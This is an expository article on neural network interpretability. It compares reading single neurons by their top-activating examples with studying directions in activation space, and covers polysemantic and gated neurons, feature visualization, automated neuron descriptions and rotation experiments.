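# What a Neuron Means: Activating Examples and Directions in Activation Space

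## What is a neuron, and what are the two ways of saying what it means?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained neural network compute. The smallest part they usually study is the neuron, a unit that takes in many numbers and puts out one. Training sets the network's weights automatically, and nobody decides beforehand what a given neuron will respond to, so researchers have to find out what it means by experiment.

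Researchers work out what a neuron means in two ways. They collect the inputs that produce its highest outputs and look for what these inputs have in common, or they treat the neuron as one of infinitely many directions in a geometric space and ask which directions carry meaning. The two approaches overlap a good deal, though people often see them as rivals. A little notation helps show where they overlap.

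### Activations as coordinates

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes the sums through a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For an input x, such as an image, a layer with n neurons produces n numbers. These form the layer's activation vector, h(x), and the i-th number is the activation of neuron i on that input. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute an activation vector at every token. For a language model, "an input" means a token together with the text before it.

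If we treat the n numbers as coordinates, every input becomes a point in an n-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2023) uses the term for one kind of layer in language models, but it makes sense for any layer.

To get a single neuron's activation back out of the vector, take a dot product, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Let e_i be the vector with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. Then the activation of neuron i is ⟨h(x), e_i⟩. This looks like a roundabout way of writing "the i-th number". Its use is that nothing in the formula requires e_i. Any other vector v of length one will do, and the result is again a single number for each input:

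⟨h(x), v⟩ = v_1·h_1(x) + v_2·h_2(x) + … + v_n·h_n(x)

The vector v is a direction, and the number is the projection score of x on v. Geometrically, the score measures how far along v the point h(x) lies. It equals the length of h(x) times the cosine of the angle between h(x) and v, so an input can score high because it points the right way or simply because its activations are large overall. The glossary that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, attached to their essay on image networks defines a direction in the same spirit, as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer, and notes that an individual neuron is one of the basis directions. (They leave the length of the vector free. Fixing it at one keeps the scores of different directions comparable.)

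With this in hand, "the inputs that activate a neuron most" has an exact meaning. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote it as

x′ = argmax over x in I of ⟨h(x), e_i⟩

where I is a set of images that the network did not see in training. In practice one keeps the images that come close to the maximum as well as the single winner, and these are the neuron's top-activating examples. Put v in place of e_i and the same line defines the top-activating examples of a direction. Either way the list depends on I. A neuron has no top examples in the abstract, only top examples within some dataset, and Szegedy and colleagues themselves cautioned that such an inspection does not explain the network's behaviour on the rest of its possible inputs.

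### Which vector, and how to read it

Since a neuron is itself a direction, "neurons or directions?" is a confusing way to describe the disagreement. It combines two choices. The first is whether to study the n vectors e_i or others found by some method. The second is how to interpret a chosen vector. A researcher can look only at its strongest examples, at inputs from its whole range of scores, including weak and negative ones, or at what happens in later layers when the score is high.

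Olah and colleagues interpreted one family of neurons in all of these ways. The neurons are in the image classifier InceptionV1, and each seems to detect curves at a particular angle. The images that activated such a neuron most strongly showed curves at the expected angle. Images that activated it moderately showed less perfect curves, or curves at a slightly wrong angle. The neurons in later layers that used the curve detectors' output responded to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. Any one of these observations could have been different without changing the others.

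The choice of which vector to study is independent of the choice of how to read it. Szegedy and colleagues read random directions by their top images, and one could also read a single neuron by its effects alone. So if a neuron's top examples look like a jumble, the neuron may be the wrong vector to study, or top examples may be a poor way to read a good vector. Much of the argument since 2013 is about which explanation is right.

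### A cat, a car and a sofa

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so we can work through it by hand, and gives three pictures the following activations. The last two columns show the pictures' projection scores on two directions that mix the neurons.

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | (1, 1)/√2 | (1, −1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 3 | 4.24 | 0 |
| Front of a car | 3 | 0 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
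| Sofa | 0 | 3 | 2.12 | −2.12 |

Neuron 1 activates equally for the cat and the car, and neuron 2 activates equally for the cat and the sofa. Someone who looked at each neuron's top examples separately would find two puzzling pairs and no neuron that specifically detects cats.

The direction (1, 1)/√2 weights both neurons equally, and the cat scores highest on it, with (3 + 3)/√2 = 4.24. The car and the sofa still score 2.12 each, half as much as the cat, so this direction is not the missing cat detector, though a reader who looks only at the top of the list could mistake it for one. No direction v gives both the car and the sofa a score of zero, because the car requires the first coordinate of v to be zero and the sofa requires the second to be zero, which would make v the zero vector.

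Whether the leftover 2.12 matters depends on the next layer. Suppose a neuron there takes the score on (1, 1)/√2, subtracts 2.5 and applies ReLU. Its activation is 1.74 for the cat and exactly zero for the other two, so for that neuron the direction does mean "cat". Another neuron in the same layer might use the score without subtracting anything, and then the car and the sofa would each activate it half as strongly as the cat. We can't tell from the scores alone which of the two happens.

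The top of the list is also a weak guide to which direction one has found, because every direction strictly between the two neuron axes puts the cat first. For instance, on a direction ten degrees from neuron 1's axis towards neuron 2's, the cat scores 3.48, the car 2.95 and the sofa 0.52. The cat comes first even though this direction barely distinguishes cats from cars.

Along the direction (1, −1)/√2, the car ranks first, the cat scores 0 and the sofa scores −2.12. This direction contrasts cars with sofas, so the bottom of the ranking is as informative as the top, and a list of top examples would show only half of the contrast.

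Another possibility is that neuron 1 stands for things found in the street and neuron 2 for things found in a living room. Both neurons would then have a definite meaning, and a cat would activate both because it is found in both places. The table fits this interpretation as well as it fits the one in which "cat" is the real unit and the neurons are arbitrary mixtures. To decide between them, we would need to test more inputs, such as a bicycle or a bookshelf, or examine what the later layers do.

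### Polysemantic neurons

Neuron 1 resembles a well-known neuron in a real network, unit 55 of layer 4e in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues used it as their example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated kinds of input.

Olah and colleagues checked whether the three kinds of picture share some curve or texture that people fail to notice, and found no common element. They used feature visualization, a technique that starts from an image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the neuron's activation, so everything in the finished image is there because it increased the activation. The results contained the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, each clearly recognisable.

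A neuron can respond to visibly different pictures without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to dog heads whichever way the dog is facing, and Olah and colleagues count that as one meaning with several facets. A neuron is polysemantic only if the things it responds to are unrelated, and whether they are is a judgement. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what the researcher treats as a single concept, and that responses which look unrelated at first may turn out to share a regularity once one knows what computation they serve. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, rejects the conclusions that the field drew from the cat-and-car unit.

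Researchers would like to explain a network through the connections between its neurons, but polysemantic neurons make this hard. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, and no one can separate these by looking at the weight. Olah and colleagues suspected that such neurons arise through superposition, in which a network spreads its concepts over shared neurons to fit more of them in. If they are right, researchers have a strong reason to look for directions other than those of individual neurons.

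### The neuron in a transformer

Most recent work concerns language models, nearly all of which are transformers. A neuron in a transformer has some extra structure, so researchers can examine more than a list of inputs.

A transformer first turns each token into a vector. That vector starts the residual stream, a running total that every later layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It does no processing of its own and serves as the channel through which layers communicate. Each block of the transformer makes two additions to it. An attention layer brings in information from other tokens, and then an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward layer) works on each token separately.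 If r is the stream, a the attention output and m the MLP output, then block i computes

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

After the last block, a matrix converts the stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to predict the next token.

The neurons are the hidden units inside the MLP layer. In the older, ungated design, a neuron does its work in three steps:

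1. It takes the dot product of the residual stream, x, with its input vector, w_in. (The model rescales the stream first, a detail that changes little here.) The result is large when the stream points along w_in.
2. It puts this number through a nonlinearity such as ReLU. What comes out is the activation.
3. It multiplies its output vector, w_out, by the activation and adds the product to the stream.

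Training fixes both vectors, and the input changes only the activation, so a neuron can vary only how much of w_out it adds. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore treat a neuron as a fixed vector that the context switches on. An older description, which Vijayakumar summarises, compares the layer to a memory. The input vector is a key that matches some pattern in the text, and the output vector is a value that makes certain next tokens more likely. Top-activating examples give direct evidence about the key but not about the value.

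These steps also connect the two approaches. The dot product in step 1 is, up to the length of w_in, a projection score on a direction in the residual stream, so every neuron in a transformer measures its input along a direction. Neurons in the image networks work in much the same way, since each takes a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below.

It matters which vector one calls "the neurons". An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. For example, one model trained in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) had a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 3,072 hidden units in each MLP layer. The layer's output also has 768 coordinates, but each is a sum over all the hidden units, not a neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that earlier comparisons between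 neurons and learned features treated the output's coordinates as the neurons. It argues for using the hidden activations instead, which form a privileged basis, meaning a set of axes that the network's own computation singles out.

### Gated neurons and their two poles

Shazeer's paper changed what a typical neuron looks like. It tested MLP layers in which each hidden unit takes two readings of the stream and multiplies them. These gated units need three weight vectors each instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the comparison fair. After full training, the SwiGLU variant predicted held-out text slightly better than the ReLU layer, with a log-perplexity (lower is better) of 1.636 against 1.677. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Qwen models use SwiGLU, and Google's Gemma models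 use a close relative.

The activation of a SwiGLU neuron is

activation = Swish(⟨x, w_gate⟩) · ⟨x, w_in⟩

where Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). For large positive z, Swish is nearly z itself. For large negative z it is nearly zero, and in between it dips slightly below zero, to about −0.28 at the lowest. The first factor therefore works as a gate. When it is close to zero, the neuron adds almost nothing, whatever the second factor may be. When the gate is open, the second factor sets the size of the activation and also its sign.

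| Gate reading | Swish of it | Linear reading | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.93 | 2 | 7.86 |
| 4 | 3.93 | −2 | −7.86 |
| −4 | −0.07 | 2 | −0.14 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −2 | 0.54 |

A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector to the stream or leave the stream unchanged. A gated neuron can also subtract the vector, just as strongly. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, illustrate this with an imagined neuron whose gate vector represents "the next token should be a verb", and whose linear input and output vectors both represent the word "review". If the stream suggests that a verb is coming, the gate opens and the neuron pushes the stream further towards or away from "review", whichever way it already points. Otherwise, the neuron does very little.

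In the last row of the table, a gate value just below zero gives a slightly negative Swish value, which reverses the sign of the result. Such activations are weak, but Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which they clearly mattered, so it is not always safe to treat Swish as a smoother ReLU.

Neurons can have strong activations of both signs, sometimes on quite different texts, so researchers have begun to describe the two signs separately. Each is called a pole; inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, defines poles as "each sign of a neuron's activation". Cammarata counts poles, where earlier surveys counted neurons. As directions, the poles are e_i and −e_i, and each has its own list of top-activating examples. Which pole is positive is an accident of training. Gerstner and Schütze note that reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's behaviour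 unchanged, because the activation and the vector it multiplies both change sign. There is thus no reason to regard the positive pole as the real one and the negative pole as a side effect. Tigges and colleagues studied a Qwen model with gated neurons and found that most of a neuron's influence on later layers came from roughly the top three and bottom three per cent of its activations.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron for which the two ways of saying what it means give very different answers. It is number 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It contributes the token "John" when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and again when the prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, since hacking software and the New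 Testament have little in common, but its output has the same effect in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. The neuron's gate opens only for negative activations, so it adds the reverse of its output vector to the residual stream, and a list of its highest positive activations would have left out both prompts.

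## How are activating examples found and turned into a description?

Top-activating examples are simple to define, but compiling a list of them involves several decisions, including whether to look at both poles. Researchers find examples by searching a dataset or create them by synthesising an input. A person or, often since 2023, a language model then describes what the examples have in common.

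### Searching a dataset

To find a neuron's activating examples, researchers run the network on a large collection of inputs, record the neuron's activation on each, and read the inputs with the highest activations. In a language model, a neuron has a separate activation at every token, so ranking whole passages requires reducing each passage to a single number. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) ranked passages for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by the neuron's highest activation anywhere in the passage. Their dataset combined a public collection of a million chatbot conversations with ten billion tokens of web text, in pieces of up to 95 tokens.

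Choi and colleagues kept separate lists of examples for each neuron's positive and negative activations. One neuron had its highest positive activations on passages that mention the eastern Sierra and the East Coast, and its strongest negative activations on passages about Portland, Puget Sound and other parts of the Pacific Northwest. They also divided the data into three parts and drew the examples from only one, so they could test each description on passages that weren't used to write it.

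A search can return only what the dataset contains, and the top results may share a feature that has no effect on the neuron. If every top photograph shows a dog on grass, we can't tell from the photographs alone whether the dog or the grass activates the neuron. Synthesis is an attempt to avoid both problems.

### Synthesising an input

Activation maximisation is the method behind the feature visualizations of the cat-and-car unit. It usually starts from random noise. At each step backpropagation, the same calculation that networks use in training, gives the derivative of the neuron's activation with respect to every pixel, and so shows which way to change it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, write the goal as

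x* = argmax over x of [a(x) − R(x)]

where a(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, and x now ranges over every possible image instead of a fixed set. To visualise a direction v, one puts the projection score ⟨h(x), v⟩ in place of a(x). R(x) is the regulariser, a penalty meant to be small for images that look like photographs and large for others.

Without the penalty, the search finds images that activate the neuron strongly but look like static. Almost all possible arrangements of pixels are unrecognisable, and many of them produce high activations. Researchers have therefore tried blurring the image slightly between steps, penalising extreme pixel values and randomly shifting the whole image by a few pixels. Nguyen and colleagues combined random shifts with a penalty on total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Like blurring, this penalty removes noise,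 but it keeps sharp edges that blurring would soften.

Even then, the pictures tended to fill with fragments, such as several ostrich heads and no bodies. Nguyen and colleagues trace this to the gradient, which at each step both strengthens the ostrich already in the picture and starts new ones elsewhere, without separating the two kinds of change. To address this, they first produced a blurry object and then updated the central pixels for more steps than the edges.

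A synthetic image reflects the researcher's choice of regulariser as well as the neuron, so we can't assume that everything in it is there because it raised the activation.

### Several facets of one neuron

A neuron that detects bell peppers has to respond to red ones and green ones, whole and sliced, alone and in heaps. Ordinary activation maximisation produces one picture that mixes these together, and starting again from different noise usually leads back to the same picture. Nguyen and colleagues started from the dataset examples instead. They worked with a variant of AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, and for a neuron in a hidden layer their method runs as follows:

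1. Take the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activate the neuron most.
2. Compute the activation vector of a whole layer for each image. In the upper layers this vector has 4,096 numbers.
3. Compress the vectors, first to 50 dimensions and then to a two-dimensional map on which similar images lie close together.
4. Divide the map into clusters, usually ten.
5. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel, and begin activation maximisation from that blurred average instead of from noise.

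For the output neurons, which each stand for one class, the roughly 1,300 training images of that class replaced the top 1,000.

Steps 2 to 4 use activation space to sort a single neuron's examples, so the procedure combines the two ways of studying a network. The results were more varied than earlier ones. The "movie theater" neuron yielded rows of seats indoors and a façade at night, and the "grocery store" neuron yielded shelves of produce, a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park. A neuron's facets looked much alike in the first two layers and differed increasingly from the third layer upwards.

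One neuron in the sixth layer seemed to blend a turtle with a scuba diver. Its top images also included whales and sharks, and Nguyen and colleagues suggested that it might detect "something underwater", but it might equally be a true mixture of separate things. The researchers tried two further techniques for tracing which parts of an image had activated such neurons, but neither showed which explanation was correct.

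The procedure can't be used to count a neuron's meanings, because the researcher sets the number of clusters in advance. The optimisation also doesn't always stay with the facet it starts from. It produced a whole pepper from an average of stuffed peppers, and for one hidden neuron it turned both a photocopier and a truck into the same yellow dog.

### Do synthetic images help people predict a neuron?

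Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well synthetic images help people predict what activates a unit in InceptionV1. Each participant saw reference images for one unit, either synthetic images or natural photographs that activated it very strongly or very weakly. The participant then saw two new photographs and had to pick the one that activated the unit strongly, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Each unit was a feature map, meaning one detector applied at every position in the image, and the experimenters ranked photographs by the detector's average activation across positions.

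| References shown | Natural images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine highest and nine lowest, first experiment (10 people) | 92% | 82% |
| Nine highest and nine lowest, second experiment (23 people) | 91% | 72% |
| One highest only, second experiment | 73% | 64% |

Synthetic images clearly helped, since people with no references did little better than chance. But photographs, which Borowski and colleagues included only as a baseline, helped more in every condition. With photographs, people also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster and were more confident. People who knew about neural networks did no better than laypeople, and units that earlier researchers had picked out as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones.

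Photographs may have an unfair advantage in this test because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural images, so this is the right test. That seems fair, though synthetic images may still be useful for inputs unlike the photographs in the dataset. A more serious limit is that the experimenters deliberately took the two test photographs from opposite ends of the unit's range, to measure the best performance possible. A score of 92 per cent therefore means that people can tell a very strong activation from a very weak one, which is much easier than predicting the activation of an ordinary picture.

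### Synthetic images of the wrong thing

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a synthetic image could depict something that has nothing to do with a unit's normal work. They showed that it could by building such a unit. Let F be a unit that responds to feathers, D one that responds to donuts, and E a small added classifier that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image in the process of synthesis. With a very large constant k, the circuit amounts to

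B = ReLU(D − k·E)
C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))
A = ReLU(B + C)

When the input is a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A responds to feathers. During synthesis, E is 0, so C is zero and only the donut unit affects the optimiser. The classifier was right 99.49 per cent of the time. Its task is easy because synthesis starts from noise and the resulting images never look quite like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 such a circuit and could make the layer's synthetic images show whatever they liked, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

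A second trick, which needed no classifier, relies on the fact that synthetic images produce much larger activations than photographs do. One can add a unit with a threshold that no photograph reaches, so that it is inactive in normal use but controls the resulting image during synthesis. In a different network, ResNet-50, this made synthesis produce nearly the same picture for all 512 units of one layer, with no change in accuracy.

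Most networks have not been tampered with, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. They studied output units because the class of each was known. For each earlier layer, they compared the activations caused by a synthetic image of a class with those caused by photographs of that class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third. A synthetic image of a cat apparently activates the cat unit through a path in the network that photographs of cats seldom use. The result covers only output units in one network and one method of synthesis, and it may not hold for units in the middle layers, where researchers use these images most.

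Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well a function's extremes can predict its other values. For neural networks in general, even if someone knows the maximum and minimum values and the inputs that produce them, no rule based on this knowledge can guarantee a better prediction elsewhere than the midpoint between the two values. This is because another network always exists that has the same extremes and behaves quite differently in between. This is a worst case, and Borowski's participants did much better with ordinary units. Geirhos and colleagues accordingly recommend using synthetic images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside dataset examples, which they note people can manipulate too.

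### Explain, simulate, score

Gradient ascent works better on images than on text because pixels can change by small amounts and tokens can't. Work on language models has therefore relied mainly on dataset examples. Reading them is the bottleneck, since a person needs several minutes per neuron and a large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons.

Automatic descriptions began with image networks. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), Network Dissection was perhaps the first such method, and it could choose only among concepts that people had already labelled in a dataset. For language models, the starting point was the system that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) presented in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They described neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, by means of the far larger GPT-4:

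1. GPT-4 receives passages on which the neuron is most active, with the activation at each token, and writes a short description.
2. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator. It receives the description and a passage without activations, and predicts the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. A program computes the correlation between the predicted and the true activations, and this is the description's score.

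If s_t is the simulated activation at token t, a_t the true one, and s̄ and ā their averages, then

score = Σ(s_t − s̄)(a_t − ā) / √[Σ(s_t − s̄)² · Σ(a_t − ā)²]

A perfect description scores 1 and a useless one about 0. The score doesn't depend on overall scale, so a description only has to predict where the activation rises and falls.

EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the description reads simply "the word stop", and treat each word as one token:

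| | Don't | stop | . | The | bus | will | stop | here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The score is 0.65, although the description is wrong about half the occurrences of "stop". The same description would score close to 1 if it were tested only on top-activating passages, where "stop" would nearly always follow "don't". Scorers usually add some random passages to penalise descriptions that are too broad, but a random passage seldom contains "stop", so the score would often not reflect this mistake.

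Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report that Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 texts through the model and described each of its 307,200 neurons from the 20 texts that activated it most. They used the top texts because random examples gave worse results. The average score was 0.151, and just over 1,000 descriptions, about a third of one per cent, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI conceded that the vast majority scored poorly and that most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply for larger models. People still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. An audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found high error rates even among the most confident descriptions.

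Low scores could mean that GPT-4 described the neurons badly or that the neurons had no short description. Bills and colleagues tried to separate the two by applying the same method to other directions in activation space. They started with a random direction in layer 10, then repeatedly described it, simulated its activations from the description, and adjusted it to correlate better with the simulation. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons, so the layer contains directions that GPT-4 can describe well. The comparison favors these directions, however, because the procedure selected them, but not the neurons, for high scores. A high score also doesn't show that the network uses the direction.

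### Better descriptions of the same examples

Choi and colleagues kept the three-step design and improved each step. They marked the active tokens in the text instead of listing a number beside every token, trained a small model as the simulator, and generated many candidate descriptions for each neuron and kept the highest-scoring one. The last change helped most. For one neuron in the final layer, the five candidates included "specific terms related to technical information" (score 0.01), a guess about stability and reliability (0.08), and the word fragments "ab", "stab" and "LAB" (0.86). All three sound equally plausible to anyone who hasn't checked them against new text.

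With 25 candidates for each pole, they described all 458,752 neurons at about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 in total. On a sample of 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged a score of 0.61, while those written by a human expert, one of the paper's authors, averaged 0.55. The expert wrote only about three descriptions per neuron, so the automatic method's lead may come partly from having more attempts. The simulator had also been trained on descriptions like the automatic ones. With a general-purpose simulator, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.38 and the expert's 0.34, a smaller gap. The model, texts and simulator all differ from those behind the earlier score of 0.151, so the higher score doesn't show that neurons became four times clearer.

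Such descriptions are now a standard resource. Neuronpedia is a website that publishes activating examples and descriptions of individual neurons. In November 2026, it announced pages for 8.6 million neurons in nine models on its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

A one-sentence description suits a neuron with only one meaning. For neurons that respond to text, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) separates multiple meanings, roughly as Nguyen and colleagues did for images. One language model writes a broad description from the top examples, another splits it into separate conditions, and a clustering program groups similar ones. A third model then rewrites each group's description up to five times, guided by its score. For neurons in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, the rewriting raised the average score from 0.453 to 0.508, and gains in other layers and models were about 0.05 to 0.10. The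 method found about five meanings per neuron in Llama and a little over two in Gemma and Qwen models.

These counts probably don't measure polysemanticity, because the program clusters sentences about the neuron, not the inputs themselves. Choi and colleagues' method had described one Llama neuron as active on the names of certain American towns, including Corvallis, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono. Liu and colleagues give it three meanings: the token "Rolla", towns known for a notable institution, and towns anywhere in the world. All the towns in the first description, including Rolla, have universities, so "American college towns" might cover them all. Liu and colleagues compare their descriptions with the earlier ones only side by side, without scores, so it is unclear whether theirs predict activations better.

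*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to describe a new direction without looking at examples. It inserts a direction from the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B into a copy of the same model, as if it were a word, and trains the copy to answer with a description. The training directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions, and already had descriptions based on examples. On directions held back from training, the copy's descriptions scored 0.456, slightly above the 0.433 for the existing descriptions. They scored only 0.34 on differences between the activations of two similar inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data. Early attempts with vectors from other parts of the network produced poor results, so the method does not yet replace examples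 for MLP neurons.

The newest systems return to examples but also create their own. MAIA, a 2024 system for image networks that Atkinson and Feucht describe, lets a language model fetch a unit's top images, generate or edit others, and measure how the activation changes before choosing a description. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) applies a similar loop to text, and Tigges and colleagues also use agents to describe neurons. For each hypothesis, the agent writes some prompts that should activate the neuron and others that should not, runs them through the model, and revises the description. If the description were "the word stop", a single prompt about a bus would reveal the error, which can't be seen in a list of top examples.

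## Do single neurons mean more than random directions?

The methods for finding and describing examples work for any direction, so describing a model's neurons one by one makes sense only if neurons are more meaningful than random directions. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues argued that they are not.

People who read a unit's top images assume that a layer's units are special axes of its activation space. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. For each of several units, they made a row of the roughly ten test images that activated it most. One row contained 0s, 5s and 6s, which all have a round stroke at the bottom. They then did the same for random directions in activation space, choosing the images with the highest projections onto each direction. One of these rows contained 3s and 2s, which share a round stroke at the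 upper right. The rows for random directions looked about as coherent as the rows for units, and the same was true for photographs in AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning is in the space as a whole rather than in individual units.

The evidence was a few rows of images judged by eye. Szegedy and colleagues reported no score and no count of the directions that looked incoherent. Their captions also join alternatives with "or", and most rows of digits will fit some description of that kind. One caption describes a unit as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and another describes a random direction as sensitive to an upper straight stroke or a lower round one.

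There is also a geometric reason to expect coherent rows from almost any direction. If v has length one, the scores of two images can't differ by more than the distance between their activation vectors:

|⟨h(x), v⟩ − ⟨h(y), v⟩| ≤ ‖h(x) − h(y)‖

The upper layers of a good classifier tend to place similar images close together. So if one 3 has the top score on v, other 3s in the same handwriting will score nearly as high, whatever v is. We may learn from a coherent row that the layer groups images sensibly, but very little about the direction.

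### Counting concepts

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, counted concepts instead of judging interpretability by eye. Their first hypothesis was that interpretability belongs to the representation as a whole, so a typical direction is interpretable, and units are interpretable only because they are directions too. Rotating the axes should then change which concepts appear but not how many. Their second hypothesis was that interpretable directions are unusual and training aligns them with the units, in which case rotation should reduce the number of concepts.

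Counting interpretable units requires a definition of "interpretable" that doesn't depend on who is looking. Zhou and colleagues built a dataset called Broden by merging several collections of labelled images. It covers 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

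The activations of a convolutional unit across an image form a coarse map. Zhou and colleagues scored each unit as follows:

1. Run the network on every Broden image and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
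4. Compare the marked pixels, M, with the pixels L that carry a given label, adding up over all images:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

IoU stands for intersection over union. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 2,000, and 300 pixels are in both, the unit's IoU for "dog" is 300/2,700, or 0.11. Zhou and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its IoU was above 0.04, and gave it only its highest-scoring label. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect, so ten dog detectors count once.

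The threshold in step 2 keeps all scores low, so the cutoff of 0.04 is less lenient than it looks. If a concept covers 5 per cent of the image area and a unit marks 0.5 per cent, the IoU can't exceed 0.1 even if every marked pixel is correct. The best bus and aeroplane detectors, in networks deeper than AlexNet, scored above 0.25. Other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

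Zhou and colleagues also asked people whether the labels fitted the units' top image patches. In conv5, the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, 71 per cent of the votes on automatic labels were positive, against 91 per cent for labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. The automatic labels are therefore rough, but they fit best in conv5, the layer they went on to rotate.

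### Rotating a layer

This layer has 256 units and comes from an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. Zhou and colleagues drew a random rotation matrix Q and replaced each activation vector f(x) with Qf(x). Each new axis mixes all 256 units, with weights around 1/16 in size, so a concept that one unit detects contributes only weakly to any new axis. The rotation loses no information, however. It preserves all distances and angles between activation vectors, and multiplying by Qᵀ before the next layer undoes it.

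The rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer unique concept detectors than the original. Zhou and colleagues also tried partial rotations, and the number fell further the more they rotated. They repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on two other datasets, Places365 and ImageNet, and the number of detectors dropped in both. These results contradict the first hypothesis and fit the second.

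The layer was about as useful for classification after the rotation. Zhou and colleagues froze an AlexNet up to its last pooling layer, just after conv5, and retrained the layers above from scratch, once with a random rotation in between and once without. The network reached 51.7 per cent accuracy with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without, compared with 50.3 per cent before retraining. A layer can therefore contain everything the classifier needs without keeping concepts on separate units. Batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales each layer's activations, also left accuracy about the same (50.5 per cent against 50.0) but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training.

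A comparison by Zhou and colleagues suggests why random directions looked so good to Szegedy and colleagues. For each of five concepts, they compared the best single unit with the best axis of the rotated layer. For most of the concepts, the unit had both a higher IoU and more convincing top patches. For heads, however, the rotated axis's top patches looked so consistent that someone who saw only these would have called it a head detector, even though its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the unit's.

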